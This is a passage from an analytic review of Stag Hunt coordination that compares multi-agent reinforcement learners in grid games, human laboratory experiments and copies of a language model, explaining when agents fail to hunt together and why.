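Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that matrix games leave out several features of real dilemmas. Real dilemmas extend over time, cooperation comes in degrees, and each player can often see what the other is starting to do. An agent also has to learn whether to cooperate while it is still learning how, and one policy may be much harder to carry out than the other, a difference that can't be represented by changing the numbers in a payoff table.

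In the hunting game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. Either wolf can catch it alone, but the reward is larger if the other wolf is nearby when it is caught. The trained wolves found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To compare such a game with a matrix game, Leibo and colleagues trained some pairs of agents in conditions that favoured cooperation and others in conditions that favoured hunting alone. They then had the resulting policies play one another and recorded the average returns in a two-by-two table called an empirical payoff matrix. The matrices for Wolfpack included Stag Hunts, Prisoner's Dilemmas and games of Chicken.

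Wolves made fewer lone captures when they had larger neural networks or learned from a larger store of past experience. According to Leibo and colleagues, hunting as a pack takes a larger network because each wolf has to respond to its partner's position, which a lone wolf can ignore. Neither change alters the game's rewards, so someone who analyzed only the payoffs would miss both effects.

### The Markov Stag Hunt

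Peysakhovich and Lerer placed two agents, a stag and two plants on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent gets 1 point for moving onto a plant. If both agents move onto the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points, but an agent that moves onto it alone loses g points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent at every step, but it can't catch an agent that keeps moving away. They called this game the Markov Stag Hunt, after Markov games, in which the players' actions change the situation they face next.

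If we treat the choice between a plant and the stag as a single decision, the Stag threshold is (1 + g)/(5 + g). Hare (collecting plants) is therefore risk-dominant only when g is above 3.

The agents learned by policy gradient over 200,000 episodes. As in the matrix game, a larger penalty reduced joint hunting, and making both agents prosocial increased it. But making only one agent prosocial helped little, whereas in the matrix game it had worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

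Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to the way the stag moves. Early in training, the agent that the stag is chasing often steps onto it by accident while its partner is elsewhere. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the hunt, to save its partner from the penalty.

A single prosocial agent did help in another grid game, Harvest, where a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Agents that move at random often pick mature plants, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other can easily learn to wait too.

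In a version of the Markov Stag Hunt where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that exploring agents were unlikely to step onto the stag at the same moment. The agents therefore received the reward for a joint hunt too rarely to learn from it.

### Shields on a grid

Chatterji and Acar built their own version of this game from what they call a sparse description, because the original code was not public. They warn against comparing their results directly with the earlier ones. Their stag stands still, and their agents update after every 100 steps, while Peysakhovich and Lerer used batches of 64 episodes averaging about 250 steps each, or roughly 16,000 steps.

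An episode lasts 200 steps on a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent gets 10 for a joint hunt, 2 for a plant and −2 for hunting the stag alone. After any harvest or attempted hunt, the plant or stag reappears elsewhere. The Stag threshold for a single choice between these rewards is one third, so joint hunting should be easier to reach than in the running example. Raising the threshold to 60% would require a penalty of 10 for hunting alone.

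| Agents | Plants | Stags | Lone attempts | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 18.74 | 0.09 | 5.50 | 13.71 |
| PPO with the weak shield | 18.73 | 12.80 | 14.25 | 68.48 |
| PPO with the strong shield | 11.33 | 77.32 | 11.07 | 386.86 |

The returns match the other columns only if the stag count includes each joint hunt twice, once for each hunter. The pair with the strong shield therefore completed about 39 joint hunts per episode, and the pair with the weak shield about 6. The unshielded pair completed about one joint hunt every 22 episodes.

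The weak shield restricts the agents only when both are next to the stag, in which case each must step onto it. The strong shield adds two rules. An agent not next to the stag must move towards it, and an agent that reaches the stag first must wait for its partner.

The strong shield is thus an almost complete set of instructions for a joint hunt. When the stag is both above and to the left of an agent, the agent can still choose which way to go first, but it has little else to decide. As with the shield that forbids Hare in the matrix game, the high score mainly shows that the rules work. The rules should also prevent lone attempts if "next to" means sharing a side. But the shielded agents still made 11 lone attempts per episode, perhaps because the program also counts diagonal cells as next to the stag, and an agent can't reach the stag from those cells in one move.

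The unshielded agents harvested too little to support Chatterji and Acar's interpretation that they chose the safe strategy, with steady harvests and little risk. Two different cells on a 5 × 5 grid are 3.3 steps apart on average, so an agent that simply walked from plant to plant would harvest about 60 in an episode and earn 120 points. The unshielded agents harvested about 9 each, and even in evaluation they earned only 16 points.

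The PPO agents did only a little better than chance. Two agents choosing randomly among the five possible moves would together harvest about 12 plants and step onto the stag alone about 6 times. The PPO agents harvested 19 plants and stepped onto the stag alone 5.5 times, so they had barely learned to forage and had not learned to avoid the stag. They learned neither strategy well in the grid world, although PPO agents had learned to play Hare almost perfectly in the matrix game.

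The agents' early experience of the stag explains why hunting would be hard to discover. If the stag and the partner are in random positions and the partner moves at random, the partner has only a 2.7% chance of stepping onto the stag at any given moment. An agent that steps onto the stag in that case loses 1.7 points on average. If the partner is already next to the stag, the chance rises to 20% and the same step gains 0.4 points on average. An agent can therefore learn the value of hunting only if it learns to take its partner's position into account.

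The weak shield removes the risk from the last step, because both agents are certain to take it once they are in place. Yet the pair with the weak shield completed only a sixth as many joint hunts as the pair with the strong shield, and made more than twice as many lone attempts as the unshielded pair. The agents approached the stag but had not learned to wait for each other, so they failed more from a lack of skill than from avoiding risk.

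In groups of five, the number of stags caught rose with the number of agents that had the strong shield, and rose most when all five shared the same networks. Cooperation in the public goods game had followed the same pattern. Part of the rise occurred because two shielded agents can catch a stag without the others. The groups with shared networks also harvested more plants as more agents were shielded. Chatterji and Acar suggest that agents may have become more opportunistic or divided the work between them. Alternatively, agents with shared networks may have learned to move around the grid more efficiently, which would help them get both plants and stags.

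### When the stag moves at random

The clearest evidence on skill comes from *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024), which changed the movement of the stag without changing the rewards. The grid is again 5 × 5, with one stag and two plants. Each agent gets 25 for a joint hunt, 2 for a plant and −1 for meeting the stag alone. An agent freezes in place once it receives a reward, and the episode ends when both have received one, so an episode resembles one round of the matrix game.

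Yasir and colleagues created eight variants by changing three features. The agents start either in the two upper corners or in random positions, the stag starts either in the centre or in a random position, and it either follows the nearest agent or moves at random. They trained independent PPO agents five times in each variant, for 4 million steps per run.

The agents mostly learned to hunt together in all four variants with a following stag and in one with a randomly moving stag. In the other three variants, the pair's combined reward rarely exceeded 4, the value of two plants. A joint hunt would have given them 50.

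The payoffs don't explain the agents' failure. The rewards give a Stag threshold of about 12%, which makes joint hunting risk-dominant, although Yasir and colleagues describe foraging that way. To check whether hunting was possible in the three difficult variants, Yasir and colleagues first trained agents with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rewards. These agents kept hunting together and earned far more than foragers.

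They then had hunters and foragers play one another to obtain empirical payoff matrices. The thresholds below are calculated from those matrices, averaged over the two players. The last column gives the range consistent with the hunters' average reward.

| Agents' start | Stag's start | Average reward with two hunters | Stag threshold | Episodes with a joint hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Centre | 15.3 | 11% | 58–63% |
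| Random | Centre | 10.8 | 14% | 38–45% |
| Random | Random | 8.4 | 19% | 28–36% |

Even after special training, a pair of hunters often failed to catch the stag. An agent deciding between these two trained policies should still choose to hunt if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its partner will. But new agents start by moving at random rather than choosing between trained policies, and a random partner is much less likely to complete a hunt than a trained one.

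Yasir and colleagues also trained a single PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. It failed in the same three variants. Because one policy chose both agents' actions, fear of a partner's choice can't explain the failure. Most likely, the policy's random exploration rarely produced a joint hunt before it had learned to forage.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that greater complexity, meaning more randomness, pushes agents towards the worse equilibrium. They found no improvement after tuning the algorithm and extending training to 48 million steps, so a lack of ordinary training is unlikely to explain the result. However, the amount of randomness doesn't predict the results very well. Agents with fixed starting positions failed when a randomly moving stag started in the centre but succeeded when its starting position was also random. Random starts may help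 by sometimes placing the stag within easy reach of both agents.

How the stag moves seems to matter more. A stag that follows one agent stays close to it, so only the other agent has to reach the stag. A stag that moves at random or runs away is harder for two untrained agents to reach at the same time. On this point, the results agree with those Peysakhovich and Lerer found with a fleeing stag.

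### Starting near the stag or near the hares

Fear can prevent agents from hunting together even when they are able to. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used a 4 × 4 grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Each agent gets 4 for a joint stag hunt and 2 if both catch hares at the same time. An agent that catches a hare alone gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. The Stag threshold is two thirds, so Hare is risk-dominant, unlike in the grid games of Yasir and of Chatterji and Acar.

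The agents started either near the stag or near the hares. Ordinary PPO agents failed to learn joint hunting from either position. When they started near the hares, they learned very early in training to catch hares.

Nguyen and colleagues compared them with three kinds of agent whose rewards also depend on their partner. Inequity-averse agents lose reward when their own payoff differs from their partner's. Guilt-averse agents lose reward when their partner earns less than they think the partner expected. The third kind are guilt-averse agents with theory of mind, which also update an estimate of what their partner believes about them.

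Suppose the partner expects 3 points and is about to catch a hare. If the agent also catches one, the partner gets only 2, and the agent loses θ points to guilt over the one-point shortfall, which leaves it with 2 − θ. If the agent hunts stag instead, it gets nothing, but the partner gets the expected 3 and there is no guilt penalty. Hunting stag is better whenever θ is above 2. Guilt has this effect only because a hare hunter gets more points when its partner hunts stag. If a hare were always worth the same, the agent's choice would not change a hare-hunting partner's score.

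All three kinds of agent learned to hunt together from both starting positions. Those with guilt aversion learned faster than inequity-averse agents when they started near the hares, and those with theory of mind learned fastest. Ordinary PPO agents failed even when they started closer to the stag. This was probably because of their incentives, since the other agents' rewards didn't make the stag any easier to catch.

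The guilt-averse agents had an advantage over ordinary learners because they received a label at the end of each episode showing whether each agent's policy had been cooperative. As with a shield, someone has to decide in advance what counts as cooperation. The inequity-averse agents are a better comparison because their reward formula uses only the two agents' payoffs. They also learned to hunt.

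### Separating fear from lack of skill

On a grid, lack of skill can make hunting the stag risky. An agent that can't reach the stag on time is an unreliable partner even if it always tries, so a sensible agent may refuse to hunt with it. Many experiments therefore change both the difficulty of the hunt and the risk of relying on a partner. For example, starting both agents beside the stag shortens the hunt and also makes a randomly moving partner more likely to arrive at the right moment.

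A partner that always goes to the stag and waits there removes most of the risk of hunting the stag alone. If an agent still can't learn to hunt with this partner, that risk probably doesn't explain the failure. Success is harder to interpret, because the partner also makes the task easier by leaving the agent only its own half of the hunt to learn.

Melting Pot is a suite of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes its "Stag Hunt in the Matrix", in which one agent under test joins seven players trained mainly to play stag, or seven trained mainly to play hare. The best response in either group is to play what the others play. An agent that plays hare in both groups has failed to adapt, but this may be because it never learned to play stag during its own training.

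In a third Melting Pot scenario, two agents under test join six players that start with stag but switch to hare for the rest of the episode once any partner plays hare against them. An agent that intends to cooperate can therefore permanently lose a partner's cooperation through one mistake. Stags can also run out if players collect more than they need. A low score could therefore come from distrust, a single error or poor use of resources, and distinguishing these causes would require a record of the agents' behaviour.

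More recent studies have used the suite for training as well. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains learners with pretrained teammates on the suite's Stag Hunt and five other games. Such teammates could be used to measure skill if the Stag Hunt results appear separately and the teammates reliably hunt stag.

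The resource-collecting game of Gonzales and colleagues, based on Melting Pot, separates the choice from its consequences more clearly. Hares lie near the agents' starting positions and stags in the corners. Each agent can see which resource the other is carrying, so a stag hunter has some warning before it meets a hare hunter. Gonzales and colleagues also track how many meetings end in joint stag, joint hare or a mismatch. Many mismatches would suggest that agents are trying to hunt stag without coordinating, while a high share of joint hare would suggest that they have settled on the safe choice. These counts omit agents that set out for a stag but never reached a meeting.

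A stronger test would combine a single controller for both agents with changes in the penalty for hunting alone. If the controller learns to hunt but two independent agents don't, the independent agents fail because each has to rely on the other. If they then begin to hunt as the penalty falls, the risk of incurring it was probably what deterred them. If the controller also fails, as it did with the randomly moving stag, the designer should first make the hunt easier to discover, for example by starting both agents beside the stag and gradually moving their starting positions further away.

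## People and language models in the same game

Most of the learners in these simulations start out playing Stag about half the time, whatever the payoffs, because they have not yet received any rewards. People in a laboratory usually read the payoff table before they choose, and a language model gets the payoffs in its prompt. Both can also reason about what a partner with the same information is likely to do. If people and language models play Stag in games where reinforcement learners settle on Hare, the payoffs alone can't explain why the learners fail to cooperate.

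### What people do when they know the payoffs

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier laboratory experiments, with 970 participants, and ran new ones. They left out treatments in which participants could talk beforehand or kept the same partner throughout. Their main measure is the highest probability of the partner choosing Hare that still leaves Stag the better reply. This equals 1 − p*, so their results can be converted to the Stag threshold.

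In the earlier experiments, people chose Stag more often when the threshold was low, but they didn't reliably follow payoff dominance or risk dominance. In two games with a threshold of one third, 96% and 100% of participants chose Stag in the eighth round. In five games with a threshold of 80%, the share ranged from 13% to 71%. In some sessions, everyone chose Stag by the eighth round even though Hare was risk-dominant.

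In the main new experiment, 70 students at Brown University each played 16 Stag Hunts at once on one screen. They played 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Joint Stag always earned 90 points and joint Hare 60, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied from game to game. The table lists the games from the lowest threshold to the highest.

| T (Hare against Stag) | S (Stag alone) | p* | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
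|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 40 | 31% | 84% | 96% |
| 25 | 30 | 32% | 81% | 96% |
| 25 | 20 | 38% | 73% | 91% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
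| 85 | 30 | 86% | 51% | 21% |
| 85 | 20 | 89% | 39% | 11% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

(When T is 25 or 45, the payoffs break the usual ordering in the same way as Chasparis's do, but the formula for p* still applies.)

If people drift towards the better reply to what others are doing, the share choosing Stag should rise when it starts above the threshold p* and fall when it starts below. Exact gradient learners behave this way, as did the students in 13 of the 16 games. The share fell in all seven games where it started below the threshold and rose in six of the nine where it started above. The three exceptions had thresholds of 43%, 47% and 55%, fairly close to the first-round shares. The average for a game can also combine groups that moved in opposite directions. In the game with a threshold of 43%, one session rose above 90% Stag and another fell below 20%.

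People therefore seem to adjust much as the simulated learners do, but they don't start near 50% in every game. In the first round, between 39% and 84% of the students chose Stag, depending on the payoffs. Knowing the payoffs gives people a head start in choosing Stag when the threshold is low, but little or none when it is high.

### The same game on its own

The game with T = 65 and S = 20 has a threshold of 62%, almost the same as in the running example. When the students played it along with 15 other games, the share choosing Stag fell from 47% to 20%. Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play only this game. A larger share of them chose Stag in the first round, and that share rose to a high level with experience.

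This is the clearest contrast with Chatterji and Acar's PPO agents, which all settled on Hare at a threshold of 60%. The contrast can arise even if people learn in basically the same way as the agents. If more than 62% of a group choose Stag at the start, Stag is the better reply to an average member, and ordinary adjustment will move the group toward Stag.

It is less clear why the presence of other games matters. One possibility is that people find 16 games too complicated. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by giving each player five actions instead of two, which also created five pure equilibria. People behaved much as they had in the simple game played alone, so a larger payoff table was not enough to discourage them from cooperating.

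Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio found in 2000 that varying the payoffs can help people cooperate. Groups of eight played 75 Stag Hunts in a row, with the payoff for Hare changing at random each round. When Hare was risk-dominant, participants chose Stag about 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% in the last ten. Stag was risk-dominant in roughly half of the rounds, so people could get used to choosing Stag in the easy games and carry the habit over to the hard ones. Tang and colleagues' reward randomisation also finds cooperation in easier games and transfers it to a harder one, but a designer has to select the successful pair. The students who saw 16 games side by side may have found it easier to treat each game differently.

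A dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain why people choose Hare. In one set of sessions, Dal Bó and colleagues replaced payment in proportion to points with a lottery for a $35 prize, in which more points gave a better chance of winning. A player who maximises expected utility should then care only about the expected number of points. By the last round, none of the 16 games showed a significant difference in choices from the ordinary sessions. This is weaker evidence against the prospect-theory agents of Waldner and colleagues, since people who misjudge probabilities could also misjudge their chance of winning the lottery.

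### How much the wrong choice loses

The Stag threshold depends on the ratio between two losses, so two games can have the same threshold even if one has much larger incentives. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three such games, each with a threshold of 80%. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with partners drawn at random from the same group.

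| R | T | P | S | Advantage of Hare against a 50/50 partner | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 15 | 53% | 31% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |

The shares are from Dal Bó and colleagues' combined data, which for the last row also include 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. All three shares started below 80% and fell, as the threshold predicts. The drop was 22 percentage points in the game with the largest incentive and 4 in the game with the smallest. Battalio and colleagues likewise found that behavior converged faster when the incentive was larger. Multiplying the payoff differences also changes how fast exact gradient learners learn, but not the direction in which they learn.

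The first-round shares are harder to explain this way, because nobody had learned anything yet. Joint Stag is worth 5 points more than joint Hare in the first game and 33 points more in the third. Unlike a learner that starts with a 50% chance of choosing Stag, people who know the payoff table can see this difference and may expect their partners to respond to it.

*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* raises a different objection, that the game with the largest incentive in Battalio's experiment also makes Hare look the steadiest. Hare's payoffs span 5 points in that game and 20 and 30 in the other two, while Stag's span 45 in all three. When the later experiment kept the ratio between the two spans constant, a larger incentive did not change how often people chose each action. Changing the ratio while holding the incentive constant had a sharp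 effect. Two games with the same p* may therefore be equally hard for a gradient learner but not for a person.

### Meeting the same partner again

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *Repetition and Signalling*, compared people who kept one partner throughout with people who changed partners every round. In the first round, 60% of those with a fixed partner chose Stag, compared with 30% of the others. Neither group had any experience of a partner yet, so the difference must come from what they expected to happen later. A player who will meet the same person again has a reason to risk a bad first round to lead by example. Over the whole experiment, fixed pairs also chose Stag more often, and the two partners chose different actions less often.

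Even repeated meetings within a group may lead people to choose Stag more often. Among the experiments with a threshold of 80%, Dal Bó and colleagues found more Stag choices where the same two people could expect to meet more often. In Battalio's experiment, with eight people and 75 rounds, any two players would meet about eleven times, compared with once or twice in other experiments. The payoffs also differed, so the number of meetings probably explains only part of the difference in Stag choices.

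People can also benefit from learning how a new partner has behaved. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared three conditions in which people knew nothing about their partner, received a non-binding message from their partner, or saw what their partner had done in the previous round. Across three simple games, including a Stag Hunt, messages and observation each led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information, though neither worked perfectly.

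Two PPO agents also stay paired for thousands of rounds, but this can help them lead by example only if they see earlier rounds and have learned to respond to them. From the start, many of Clark and Sefton's participants acted as if they expected their partner to respond.

### People who have to discover the payoffs

The human experiment in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* comes closer to the position of a reinforcement learner, because its participants didn't know the payoffs. Each of 45 pairs played at least 100 rounds on a computer. Both players started from the same place on a horizontal grid and could move left or right towards two reward areas, each 20 steps away. They had to find out by trial which was the stag and which the hare. Each step used some of a player's energy, but the equal distances meant that this favoured neither reward. The players could see each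 other move but couldn't communicate.

Each player earned four times as much from joint Stag as from Hare, and nothing from hunting stag alone. The Stag threshold was therefore 25%, as in the paper's main simulations. The pairs chose joint Stag in 2,915 of 5,186 rounds (56%), joint Hare in 1,408 (27%), and different rewards in 863 (17%).

The paper presents this as agreement with its simulations, but its slow learners ended at Stag in about 90% of runs. The human figure of 56% is closer to that of the fast, error-free learners, which ended at Stag in about half of runs. The paper treats those learners as an unrealistic starting point.

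Even that resemblance may be accidental, because 56% is a share of rounds and the simulated figures are shares of runs. The total would have been about 56% if 25 pairs had always hunted stag and the other 20 never had, or if every pair had hunted stag in 56% of its rounds. Only the first pattern would resemble the simulations, where each pair settles permanently on one action. The 17% of rounds with a mismatch also differ from the simulations, where pairs that have settled mismatch only if the agents make mistakes.

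Seeing the partner move also makes the task easier. A player who sets off towards the stag can turn back if the partner goes the other way, while the simulated agents must choose at the same moment. The paper acknowledges this difference. It also counts the first joint outcome the two players selected in each round, which came after a third of a second on average. That is probably too soon for both to have walked 20 steps, so the counts may describe which way the players set off more than which rewards they reached.

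Participants who had to discover the payoffs chose Stag in about 65% of all their choices, at a threshold of 25%. In the experiments with known payoffs, participants chose it at least 96% of the time by the eighth round, at a threshold of 33% and with changing partners. The 65% figure includes early rounds in which people were still exploring, and the tasks differed in many other ways. Still, the participants who had to discover the payoffs chose Stag much less often, despite a lower threshold, a fixed partner and a view of that partner's moves. This suggests that part of the gap between people and reinforcement learners arises because the people are told the payoffs and the learners have to discover them. A fairer comparison with PPO would use people who aren't shown the payoff table, or agents that start with the first-round choices of people who are.

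### Ten copies of a language model

Language models get the payoffs in words. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, play a Stag Hunt for 20 rounds. A copy that chose hare always received 12. A copy that chose stag received 20 if all ten chose it and nothing otherwise. The copies couldn't exchange messages. The model's weights stayed fixed, so a copy could adapt only by using the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

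The unanimity rule makes this game much harder than it looks. A copy should choose Stag if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all nine others will, since 12/20 = 0.6. If the others choose independently, each with probability q, the condition is

20 × q⁹ > 12, which gives q > 0.6^(1/9) ≈ 0.94.

If nine partners each played Stag 90% of the time, all nine would play it together in only 39% of rounds, and Stag would earn 7.7 on average. Gradient learners that started at 50% would have almost no chance of finding joint Stag, because nine such partners would all choose it in only one round out of 512 on average. Stag would then earn about 0.04 per round, compared with 12 for Hare.

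After each round, every copy learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many copies had chosen Hare. Ilami and Heydari also added links, each of which let one copy see another's past actions. They varied the number of links from 0 to 90, where every copy could see all the others, and ran 12 games for each number of links they tested.

Ilami and Heydari measured the group's total payoff with a discount factor of 0.95. Ten copies that hunted stag together in every round would score 2,566. Ten that always hunted hare would score 1,540, which is 60% of that maximum and requires no cooperation. The average was 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90, but there was no significant trend across the seven levels of linking. Ilami and Heydari describe the result without links as near-optimal coordination. That is generous, because those groups gained about half of what they could have gained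 over always hunting hare. Groups with every link gained about 85%.

A few very bad games probably pulled down the average for groups without links. The average was higher with every link than with none, but a randomly chosen game with every link was slightly more likely to score below a randomly chosen game without links than above it. This could happen if most groups without links did very well and a few did much worse than hare hunters. Under unanimity, a single copy that keeps choosing Hare leaves the other nine with nothing for as long as they keep choosing Stag.

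It isn't surprising that the links made little difference, because the count of hare hunters already shows how far the group is from success. Knowing which copies chose Hare adds little when all ten must choose Stag. In the same study's public goods game, where each agent gains by contributing less, more links lowered the group's payoff because the copies tended to imitate low contributions.

These groups did far better than ordinary learners could from an even start, but the prompt helped them a lot. It included the name of the game, every payoff, and a statement that everyone would earn "far more" by coordinating on Stag. Dal Bó and colleagues, by contrast, labelled the two actions "1" and "2" for their participants. Ilami and Heydari also chose the unanimity rule because the model had coordinated too easily in pilot runs where a hunt needed fewer copies. They tested only one model and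 caution that others may behave differently.

Cooperation also depends on how similar the players are. Ten copies of a language model with the same prompt all have the same probability of choosing Stag in the first round. If that probability is 99%, all ten will choose Stag about 90% of the time. Ten people would have different expectations of each other, and the hunt would fail if even one of them doubted the others enough to choose Hare.
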